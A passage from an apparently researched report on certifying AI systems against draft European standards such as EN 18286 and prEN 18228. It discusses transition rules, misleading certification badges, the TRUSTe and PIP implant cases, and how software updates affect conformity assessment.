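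The change to the intended users could matter more, even if it altered no requirement. Suppose the maker of an ordinary spam filter had obtained a certificate to the enquiry draft. Naderi and colleagues estimate that such a company could use about 47 per cent of the later text as it stands and another 37 per cent with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent concerns legal duties that the company does not have. They warn that because the standard defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, "quality" is almost an empty statement unless the company clearly declares how it applied the standard. The certificate would still be accurate, but a buyer would have good reason to question its purpose.

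Some requirements were unlikely to change because they repeat the law. The enquiry draft gives companies two days to report a serious incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days if somebody has died and 15 days in other cases. These deadlines come from the AI Act, so the committee could not lengthen them. It had more freedom to change material it wrote itself, such as the criteria for choosing suppliers or the procedure for planning changes to a system that keeps learning. An assessor who has to work from a draft could mark which requirements come directly from the law and expect most changes in the others.

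Legislators can also change the law while the committee is working, as they did with Article 17(2) in July 2026. That change probably made little difference here, because the enquiry draft's annex on the AI Act lists Article 17(2) as "not covered".

The public evidence shows that the committee revised the text after the enquiry, but not how many requirements it changed. An assessor that owns both versions could count the requirements that are new, stricter, looser or removed, and publish the totals without reproducing the text. That would give other assessors a measured rate of change for at least one AI standard.

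### The fast track, and why EN 18286 did not need it

By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines for the AI Act standards. To free up experts' time, their technical boards, which supervise the committees, had decided on 30 September to postpone new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through their public enquiries.

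Two weeks later, the boards adopted the fast track, which lets a standard skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then comment on the results before the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Skipping the vote saves time mainly because the committee also skips a revision. It keeps the enquiry comments for the next edition, which it starts immediately.

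This makes the enquiry vote more important. CEN's voting policy, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, advises a member that submits technical comments to vote yes only if it could accept the draft even if its comments were not adopted, since the formal vote might not take place. A national body that finds a serious gap in an otherwise useful draft must therefore choose between voting no, which could delay the standard, and accepting the gap for at least one edition.

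EN 18286 appears to have taken the ordinary route. iTeh Standards records the close of a vote for "Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026, and the BSI slides cite an "FprEN", the prefix for a final draft that goes to a formal vote. The change to the scope also fits, because it shows that the committee revised the text after the enquiry. It had less than 20 weeks to do so, because the 20 weeks between the end of the enquiry on 22 January and the close of the vote included the voting period.

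A company assessed against the enquiry draft in December 2025 therefore faced a full round of revision to that draft. If prEN 18228, the risk management draft, takes the fast track instead, its first published edition would have the same technical requirements as the enquiry text that companies were assessed against. Those companies could then face a revised edition fairly soon, perhaps with many changes, because the committee would have saved the enquiry comments for it. Until then, buyers would rely on a standard with faults that experts had already reported.

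CEN also plans to change its general rules. Under *Improving the EN Development Process*, from the first quarter of 2027 it could publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry if the committee had considered every comment and agreed no technical changes. If the committee made technical changes, members would have to hold a formal vote. This is stricter than the AI fast track, which allows the committee to put comments aside. An assessor would know that a standard published under this rule without a formal vote had the same technical content as its enquiry draft.

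Even on the ordinary route, CEN considers technical comments on a final draft only for the next revision or amendment, so EN 18286 may already have a list of proposed changes.

### How small risks add up

A certificate can become outdated even if each requirement is likely to survive. Suppose a certificate to a draft covers 100 requirements, which is realistic because the enquiry draft of prEN 18286 has more than 100 sentences containing "shall". Suppose also that each requirement has a 2 per cent chance of changing in substance before publication, and that a company that met the old version fails the changed one half the time.

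Each requirement then has a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure (0.02 × 0.5). If the requirements are independent, the chance that the company meets all 100 in the published standard is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With 40 requirements, it is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent.

These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table shows the result for different chances that a requirement changes, with the other assumptions held fixed.

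| Chance that each requirement changes | Company still meets all 40 | Company still meets all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% |
| 2% | 67% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% |

The assumption that changed requirements cause failures half the time could be wrong in either direction. If the committee mostly removes or relaxes requirements, as it may have done with continual improvement, few companies will fail because of the changes. If it mostly tightens them in response to complaints that the draft is too weak, more will fail.

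Independence is the least realistic assumption. A committee that rethinks its approach to suppliers will probably change several related requirements at once, and a company with poor control of its suppliers may fail all of them. Suppose the 100 requirements form 20 groups of five, that the five in each group always change together, and that the company either meets all five or fails all five. The company then has 20 separate chances to fail, so the probability that it still meets everything rises to 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent.

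Companies fail one requirement on average in both versions. They often fail one or two when failures are independent. When failures come in groups, most companies fail none, but the rest fail at least five. The 37 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often a certificate would stop matching the standard and understates how serious the mismatch would be.

The example also shows why it is better to update an assessment than to assume it still holds. On average, only two of the 100 requirements change. Someone has to compare all 100 with the published text, but if the evidence on the other 98 is still recent, the assessor may need to re-examine the company on only those two. Without this update, the assessor cannot truthfully tell buyers that the company meets the published standard, even if it probably does.

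### Transition rules for published standards

Committees also change published standards, and certifiers and regulators have well-tested ways of dealing with these changes. They usually give companies a transition period during which the old edition still counts.

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is the closest model for an AI management standard. Its 2022 edition reorganised the security controls and reduced them from 114 to 93, mostly by merging existing ones, even though it added 11 new controls on subjects such as cloud services and threat intelligence. The IAF, the association of accreditation bodies, published its transition rules in August 2022, while the standard was still a final draft. ISO and the IEC published the standard that October, and certified companies had 36 months, until 31 October 2025, to move to it.

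During the transition period, a company with a certificate to the 2013 edition compared its controls with the new list, and an auditor checked both the comparison and whether the new controls worked. The IAF required at least half a day of extra audit time if the auditor did this during a recertification audit, and at least one day otherwise. When the period ended, any remaining certificates to the 2013 edition expired or the certification bodies withdrew them.

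The early rules let everyone plan before the standard was published, but certificates issued against the final draft were still not acceptable. The IAF could announce the length of the transition in August because the length did not depend on the exact wording of the new controls.

The FDA takes a different approach because it decides on a device at one point in time. When it recognises a new edition of a standard, it names the last date on which it will accept declarations of conformity to the old one. In December 2019, it recognised the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, and it accepted declarations of conformity to the 2007 edition until 25 December 2022.

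A device that the FDA cleared on the basis of such a declaration stays cleared after the end date. The FDA decided on the evidence available at the time, and the new edition does not reopen that decision. This is easier to defend for a device with a fixed design than for an AI system that its developer updates every month, though the FDA can require a new application for a significant change to a device.

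The European Commission can set the length of a transition period according to how much time and money a change requires. In a 2026 decision on medical device standards (available on EUR-Lex), it allowed a five-year transition period for EN ISO 15223-1:2021, which covers the symbols on device labels, after industry representatives told it how much time and money manufacturers would need to change their labels worldwide. The 2009 European edition of ISO 14971 had no transition period.

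A harmonised standard for the AI Act could follow either kind of timetable. The annex to the enquiry draft of EN 18286 warns that the presumption of conformity lasts only as long as the Official Journal lists the standard. If the committee produces a second edition, companies that use the first will need to know both when the new edition comes out and when the Commission plans to withdraw the reference to the first.

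### When the transition period is too short

A transition period works only if there are enough assessors to recertify everyone before it ends. The EU faced this problem when it replaced its medical device directives with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Certificates under the old directives were due to become invalid by 26 May 2024 at the latest. In October 2022, notified bodies reported they had received 8,120 applications for MDR certificates but had issued only 1,990. They estimated they might issue a total of about 7,000 by May 2024.

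Nearly 23,000 certificates had been issued under the old directives, and about 17,000 of these were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Old and new certificates do not match one to one, but the gap between their numbers was far too large to close in time. Many manufacturers had also prepared too slowly. Without an extension, hospitals could have lost access to devices that nobody had found unsafe.

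In March 2023, the European Parliament and Council therefore adopted Regulation (EU) 2023/607. It extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the highest-risk devices, including many implants, and to the end of 2028 for lower-risk ones. To get the extra time, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by 26 September. The device also had to keep meeting the old directive, undergo no significant changes to its design or purpose, and pose no unacceptable risk.

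These conditions addressed the objection that extensions reward companies for waiting, since a manufacturer that did nothing lost its certificate on the original schedule. However, manufacturers that had already paid for an early MDR assessment gained less than they might have expected, because slower competitors could stay on the market for several more years.

The AI Act has also been postponed, but companies had no older AI certificates for legislators to extend. The postponement also gives no legal effect to assessments that companies have already obtained against draft standards.

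The table compares the transition rules.

| Change | Time allowed | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, 2013 to 2022 edition | 36 months | Old certificates, until 31 October 2025 |
| ISO 14971 at the FDA, 2007 to 2019 edition | About three years for new declarations | Devices already cleared |
| EU device directives to the MDR | Extended from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028 | Old certificates, if the manufacturer met the conditions |

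### What the holder of a draft certificate gets

All of these rules protect people who relied on something official: a published edition, a recognised standard or a certificate under a law in force. The authorities had accepted the old requirements as good enough, so they could reasonably tolerate them for a few more years, but no authority has accepted the requirements in a draft. A draft also has no accredited certificates for a transition rule to extend, no reference in the Official Journal to withdraw and, normally, no FDA recognition number.

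As a result, a company with an accredited certificate can be further from the coming standard than a company without one. In September 2022, for example, one company might have held an ISO/IEC 27001:2013 certificate without ever having considered the new controls on threat intelligence. Another, with no certificate, might have passed an assessor's check of its security against the final draft of the 2022 edition. The first company could have kept its certificate valid for up to three more years.

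The difference makes sense if transition periods are meant to provide continuity, not technical quality. Customers had signed contracts that required ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and thousands of those customers would have been in difficulty if the old certificates had lapsed overnight. Few contracts can depend on a certificate to a draft standard if sellers describe it accurately. If such certificates became common, their holders could make the same argument about disruption, and the committee would face pressure to keep the published text close to the draft.

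First editions are the hardest case because there are no earlier certificates for a transition rule to protect. When prEN 18228 becomes a European Standard, it will be a first edition, so companies assessed against the May 2026 draft will officially start in the same position as companies that did nothing. They should still have a practical advantage, because they will have risk files, test records and staff who know the subject.

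An accreditation body can choose to help those who used a draft move to the final standard. The Standards Council of Canada did this for its first AI certifier when the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 replaced the draft, but the Council had itself accepted the draft and was able to manage the change. A company that buys a certificate against a draft standard from an unaccredited assessor has no accreditation body to manage the change, and can expect only what its contract promises.

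That contract could include the useful parts of the official rules. Like the IAF, the assessor could explain how it will handle the change before the standard is published. It could promise to compare the draft with the published standard within, say, 60 days, list the requirements that changed in substance, and quote a price for examining the company on those alone. Like the FDA, it could set a last date for issuing reports against the draft. Earlier reports would remain accurate records of what it had found.

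The assessor should give a draft certificate a short fixed life, with an earlier end if the standard is published first and the company does not pay for the update. A three-year transition period is reasonable for a company moving between two approved editions, but it would let a draft certificate circulate long after buyers could have asked for one to the published standard. The end date should be fixed because publication may slip, as it has repeatedly for the AI Act standards, and a certificate that lasts "until the standard is published" could still be in use years after the assessor last looked at the company.

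## What readers take a certificate to mean, and who is liable when it misleads

A company that passes an audit of its quality management can truthfully print "certified to EN 18286" beside a picture of its hiring software. A buyer who sees the two together may wrongly conclude that somebody tested the software and found it fair. Readers often see only a badge or a line of text, without the statement of scope that would correct the mistake.

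### Why the law looks at the impression

A seller can mislead people without writing anything false, for example by leaving out a limitation or putting a true claim in the wrong place. Courts and regulators therefore ask what the audience is likely to believe. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), which covers sales to consumers, a factually correct advertisement is still misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect what they decide to buy.

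The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, regardless of their effect on consumers. A seller may not display a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation. It also may not claim that a public or private body has approved a product when the body has not, or when the seller does not comply with the terms of the approval. A company that kept a badge on its website after its certificate had expired would probably break these rules. A company with a genuine badge for meeting a draft standard probably would not, because the assessor did award it, so an authority would have to rely on the general test and show what the badge led consumers to believe.

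Many AI systems are sold to businesses, and a separate law, Directive 2006/114/EC, protects businesses from misleading advertising. It has no list of banned practices, but its test also depends on how an advertisement is presented and how it is likely to affect the people it reaches. Regulation 765/2008, the law on accreditation, also bans markings that could mislead people about the CE mark, which manufacturers use to indicate that a product meets EU law. An AI badge that resembled the CE mark would be risky even if every word on it were accurate.

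In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. It considers whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and to affect their choices.

### What studies of labels have found

The evidence on how people read AI labels is thin and mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on software that gives investment advice, summarises several earlier results. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that AI certification labels had no effect. Other researchers proposed a "trust tipping point", below which a label can raise people's trust in a system and above which it adds nothing. Todd and Seay (2020), using two large surveys of investors, found that about 71 per cent of those who had used a robo-advisor said designations were very important when looking for a financial adviser. This finding reflects only what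 investors say they value, and it concerns advisers' credentials rather than certificates for software.

The same work describes labels as cues that people can process with almost no effort. If so, a badge is useful because readers do not have to study it, and they could easily overlook a small word such as "draft". This prediction comes from theory, and none of these results tests it.

More detail on the label may not help. In interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some people worried that technical metrics would overwhelm or bore users of AI systems, although one thought a power consumption figure made a model's performance easier to grasp. Many liked the idea of a central body issuing the labels, but readers who rely on the issuer's name have even less reason to read the details.

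The reinsurer Gen Re observed that people take the CE mark to mean a product has been "put through its paces", although many marked products have not been tested thoroughly. Gen Re gave no survey data, but insurers see the claims that follow when products fail.

An evaluation provider could run an inexpensive test of whether buyers understand its qualifiers. It could show some buyers "certified to EN 18228" and others "assessed against the May 2026 draft of EN 18228", then ask both groups what the assessor had found and whether the standard was final. If both groups gave the same answers, the word "draft" would not be changing how buyers understood the claim.

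### Certified websites that behaved worse

The evidence is better on whether readers are right to trust a mark. TRUSTe, an American company, awarded a privacy seal that sites such as eBay displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular on the web.

Edelman measured how the sites behaved with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs each site offered, installed them on a virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. Edelman then looked up the sites in the member lists of TRUSTe and of BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

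| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal should therefore have made visitors more cautious, even though nearly 95 per cent of certified sites were trustworthy.

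The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and its type of web address. It was smaller but still present when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

He explains the result by adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. A dubious site has much to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. The sites it certified also paid its fees. TRUSTe reported withdrawing only two certificates in ten years, and concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

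The membership seems to have got worse over time. According to SiteAdvisor's data, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor visited.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaint record. Its members did better than other sites, but with only three failures, the difference was not statistically significant. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

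SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how much email a site sent or what software it offered. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and a single address entered there received 485 emails a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could pass them to other companies and still deserve its seal under TRUSTe's criteria. Edelman defends his measure by arguing that users care about spam and spyware and treat a seal as a general sign of good practice. That is plausible, but he did not survey users, and he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

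TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Those figures show how much work TRUSTe did with applicants and are compatible with Edelman's finding about the sites that passed.

Edelman also considers why readers did not learn to ignore the seal. Some readers may learn slowly and go on trusting a mark because its first holders were reputable. Sites can measure whether a seal brings in customers, and hundreds renewed theirs every year. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, but few visitors to a checkout page can have known that.

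### The yearly checks that TRUSTe skipped

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe. TRUSTe's website said that companies with its seals were recertified every year, but the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to recertify companies annually in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The charge did not concern how strict TRUSTe's criteria were.

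A company whose review TRUSTe had skipped could still truthfully say it held a TRUSTe seal, but the promise that somebody had checked it in the past year was false. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe replied that it had missed less than 10 per cent of its reviews. But visitors could not tell which seals were out of date, so the missed reviews made every seal less trustworthy.

The FTC also objected to standard wording that TRUSTe had given clients for their privacy policies, which described TRUSTe as a non-profit. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 and did not require clients to correct the description.

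TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or giving other companies the means to do so, for example through inaccurate model language. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that advocacy groups called the payment far too low to deter anyone. The FTC answered that the payment was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews.

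The part about model language matters to AI assessors, who often give clients a badge and a sentence to display beside it. The order binds only TRUSTe, but it suggests that an assessor can get into trouble for a misleading sentence even if it appears only on clients' websites. An assessor that promises quarterly tests, as some AI schemes do, should also remove the badge when a test is missed.

### What TÜV Rheinland had certified

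The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After EU law moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined PIP's design file, which named a Nusil-brand gel, and certified the design in March 2004.

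PIP had been using an unauthorised gel since October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and health authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. TÜV Rheinland's certificates covered a quality system and a design on paper. They did not establish what was inside any particular implant, although a patient who heard that her implants were certified could easily have thought they did.

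Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the court held that the device directive then in force imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body had to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but whether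 patients could claim damages depended on each country's law.

### How French and German courts differed

The French courts took several years to agree. As the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland and a sister company liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, in a separate action, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. It ordered the company to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

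The courts decided the question of fault from PIP's purchase records. PIP hid its orders of unauthorised gel but did not falsify its orders of Nusil gel. It bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. The Cour de cassation agreed in May 2023 that the mismatch between purchases and production was an obvious warning sign and justified an unannounced visit, which would have uncovered the fraud.

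The Cour de cassation did not accept the appeal court's reasoning on damages, which had blamed the auditors for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it. It sent that part of the case to an appeal court in Lyon. In another ruling the same day, it criticised judges who had ruled that the duty to make an unannounced visit arose no earlier than September 2006, even though the records had shown the problem before then. An assessor's liability can thus depend on when its own files first contained a warning.

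Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (2017), dismissed Schmitt's appeal. The lower court had found no breach of duty, because announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious, and the Bundesgerichtshof was bound by that finding. *Regulating certification bodies in the field of medical devices* (Glinski and Rott, 2019) uses the case as an example of how national liability laws can produce different results from the same EU rules.

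The gap between German and French courts has since narrowed. In a health insurer's claim for operations on 26 women, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that patients could in principle sue a notified body for negligence. The judges reasoned that if only manufacturers could sue notified bodies, for being too strict, those bodies would have an incentive to be lenient. They sent the case back to the lower court in Nuremberg because it had not examined whether TÜV Rheinland had broken its duties. Courts in both countries accept that such liability is possible, but the French courts have gone further and found fault.

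The German judges rejected the insurer's other argument, that TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP also protected the patients. Patients had not seen TÜV Rheinland's work, and the CE mark was a legal condition for selling implants, "not a special quality seal" in which they could place extra trust. Gen Re's remark suggests that many people do see the mark as such a seal, but the court was deciding only how much trust it deserved in law.

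This reasoning may protect voluntary AI assessors less than it first appears to. The judges contrasted the CE procedure with expert reports that a client commissions to win a third party's trust. An expert who can foresee that someone will base an economic decision on such a report may owe that person duties under the client's contract. AI companies usually buy voluntary certificates to show to customers. A German court could therefore decide that a customer who relied on one has a stronger contractual claim than the PIP patients had, though the conditions are strict and no AI case has been cited on the point.

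### Phrases on AI certification pages

AI assessors and their clients often use phrases weaker than "certified". Whether such a phrase implies a verdict depends on who uses it and what appears beside it.

| Wording | What is enough to make it true | What a buyer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" | The company used the standard as a guide | An assessor found that the company meets it |
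| "AI Act readiness review" | Somebody looked for gaps | The company has few gaps left |
| "Ready for the AI Act" | The company has made some preparations | The product would pass today |
| "Based on the draft of prEN 18228" | Some criteria came from the draft | The product meets the whole draft |
| "Certified to ISO/IEC 42001" | An auditor approved the management system | The company's AI is safe |

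Calling a product "ready for" a standard comes closest to a verdict, because it implies that the product will pass. "Readiness review" only names a service, and the review can end with a long list of faults. In July 2026 the testing and certification company SGS offered both readiness reviews and gap assessments on its page about EN 18286. Those terms describe what SGS does without promising a result. The risk is that a client will buy a readiness review and then call its product "AI Act ready".

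A clearer problem on the same page is that SGS offers reviews that include "other harmonized standards, such as prEN 18228 (AI Risk Management) and prEN 18282", although both are still drafts. Specialists will recognize this from the prefix "prEN", but other readers will take "harmonized standards" to mean that the standards are finished. Changing the phrase to "draft standards" would fix this.

"Aligned with" is harder to judge because it can describe almost any amount of effort. In a BSI survey reported in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), 26 per cent of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has just started could give that answer. If it put "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" beside a certification body's logo, readers would probably assume that the body had checked the claim.

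Even a real certificate can be oversold. In the same announcement, BSI said that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that companies' "AI systems are developed and managed responsibly, transparently and ethically". The certificate covers only the management system, but "ethically" is a judgment about the AI systems themselves. BSI also warned about a "wild west" of unchecked providers, so it has good reason to keep its claims narrow.

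"Based on the draft of" is the most modest of these phrases as a description of a method, but it omits which edition the assessor used, how much of the draft they applied, and whether the product passed. When the phrase appears below a badge or the word "certified", readers will probably assume the product passed.

Accredited product certifiers already have to police clients' claims about certification. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), which sets out the requirements of ISO/IEC 17065, includes a contract term that limits clients' claims to the certified scope and forbids statements the certifier considers misleading. Clients that give others copies of a certificate must reproduce it in full or as the scheme specifies. If a client misuses a mark, the certifier must act, for example by withdrawing the certificate, publicising the misuse or going to court. These rules complement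 the European ban on putting unassessed claims in the certificate itself. An unaccredited assessor can write the same terms into its contracts, but nobody checks whether it enforces them.

### Whether business buyers read more closely

Certifiers can reply that studies of web shoppers are weak evidence about companies that buy AI. A bank can refuse to sign until it has the full report, and its staff will probably notice that a certificate covers a management system, not a model. The law partly allows for this argument, since a statement that would mislead a consumer may not mislead a specialist.

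The evidence about careful buyers is mostly indirect. Guides written for buyers of AI agents, and one Canadian certifier's account of its clients' questions, suggest that such buyers exist but do not show how common they are. The surveys and interviews on labels cannot show this either, because they mainly concern investors and users.

Professionals can also misapply standards or be misled by certificates. Device manufacturers often cite standards incorrectly, even though they are writing for expert reviewers at the FDA. TRUSTe's business clients paid for yearly reviews that did not happen. They may not have noticed, or they may have been content to keep a seal that brought in customers. Distributors and a clinic were among those who sued TÜV Rheinland over the PIP implants. They were professional buyers, but they could not have learned which gel PIP was using even by reading the certificates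 carefully.

A provider that relies on its readers being experts should make sure that only experts receive the claim, which rules out a badge on a public website.

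## Whether these precedents fit AI systems

Customers usually buy a router or an infusion pump with the same design that the laboratory tested. The maker of an AI system may replace the underlying model a week after the test, and rewriting the system's instructions can also change how it behaves. Older certification practice fits AI only if the standard specifies what to measure, the product stays recognisably the same, and test results predict behaviour in use.

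### What the AI standards ask a tester to measure

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, requires a provider to write test plans and procedures for each AI system. These must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider chooses the methods and the limits. The tests must be reproducible and must suit the system's intended purpose and the misuse the provider can foresee. For more on testing accuracy, the draft refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which is also a draft.

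An auditor can therefore fault a company for having no limit, but would have to argue that a generous limit does not suit the system's purpose in order to fault the company for setting it. The clearest exceptions are the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which anyone with access to the company's records can check.

CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft, prEN 18228, also leaves the pass mark to the provider. One clause covers how to set criteria for the risks that remain after the provider has reduced them. A short clause on testing has headings for a test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. These headings apply to any AI system, so the clause probably does not prescribe a particular test for, say, bias in hiring.

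The draft also defines its terms more broadly than buyers might expect. A "test item" can be a requirements document or a user guide as well as software, and "verification" can consist of reviewing documents. A company could truthfully say it had tested and verified something under the draft even if nobody had run the software.

Some of the draft's content is easier to check. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft ranks safe design first among ways of reducing risk, followed by protective measures and then information and training for users. An assessor could check whether a company tried to remove a biased input from its hiring software before settling for a warning to recruiters.

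The order of these measures does not determine how much risk may remain. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable risk to the older safety regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This could help an assessor explain a judgement, but assessors could still disagree about what is reasonable.

The enquiry draft of EN 18286 repeats a passage from ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Under this passage, a company that fails a requirement must keep evidence of the failure, what it did about it and the results. An auditor can check that these records exist, but the passage sets no limit on the number of failures.

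### The evidence each claim would need

The FDA asks for more evidence when a standard does not specify the test method or the pass mark. The table applies that approach to the AI documents, although the FDA has no role in certifying hiring software.

| Document | Test methods | Pass marks | Evidence to give the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None for particular products | Set by the organisation | The full audit report, with the organisation's objectives and chosen controls |
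| EN 18286, judged by its enquiry draft | Chosen by the provider | Chosen by the provider, except for incident deadlines | Test reports and limits, plus incident records |
| prEN 18228 | Apparently chosen by the provider | Chosen by the provider | Test reports, risk criteria and reasons for using a draft |
| prEN 18281, on computer vision | Included | Probably left open | The criteria used and a summary of the results |

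The FDA's approach needs some adapting for management systems, where an audit report is only the nearest equivalent of a test report. The approach fits prEN 18228 well. The FDA recommends only a summary report for ISO 14971, a similar standard for devices, so a buyer might not need every page of the test records for prEN 18228 either.

Committees are working on more specific methods. The iTeh Standards catalogue describes prEN 18281 as a set of evaluation methods whose main metrics draw on ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for measuring how well a system classifies things. It also describes *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* as a draft on analysing AI systems beyond ordinary testing. The analysis accounts for continuous learning and unexpected behaviour and can suggest further test cases.

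Shared methods would make results easier to compare, but shared pass marks will be harder to agree on, because an error rate that is tolerable in a system that sorts holiday photographs is far too high in one that reads medical scans.

### Updates, prompts and tools

The FDA recommends that manufacturers do most testing on the "final finished device", including its packaging and sterilisation where these apply. A manufacturer that tests anything else should explain why the differences do not matter. For AI hiring software, testing the model alone would leave out the rest of the finished product, which includes the developer's instructions to the model (the prompt), the tools the model can use and any filters on its output.

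The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke defines this as a change after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements for the system or alter its intended purpose.

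The table applies this definition to software that ranks job applicants, assuming that the provider had not planned any of the changes.

| Change | Probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt | No, if tests show no effect on compliance |
| Replacing the language model | Yes, if accuracy or another required property changes enough to affect compliance |
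| Letting the software search applicants' social media | Probably, because the new data could affect several requirements |
| Advertising the ranking software as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss | Possibly, even if the code stays the same |

Advertising matters because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales materials and statements. In the example of the replaced model, the provider has to test the new version before it can know whether compliance has changed. For hiring software, the provider makes that judgment itself, and no notified body reviews it.

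Under CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, the provider must validate even a modification that is not substantial before releasing it. The provider must also have procedures for detecting unintended changes, which could presumably include an outside supplier replacing a model without notice.

The draft requires the provider to identify each version of a system, but only recommends linking that version to the exact model and datasets. The recommendation does not mention prompts or tools. An assessor who wants a certificate to identify the tested product should record the version, model, datasets, prompts and tools.

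An EN 18286 certificate can remain valid after a product update because it covers how the organisation works, including how it manages changes. A report on whether a ranking system treats men and women equally may be out of date as soon as the developer replaces the model. An assessment against prEN 18228 falls between the two, since the company's procedures may still be sound while its risk file describes software it no longer sells.

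A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the uses listed in the Act and up to five for AI in regulated products, which is a long time for software that changes every month. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets.

### Planned changes to medical software

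Medical device regulators deal with software that changes. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices two years later. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

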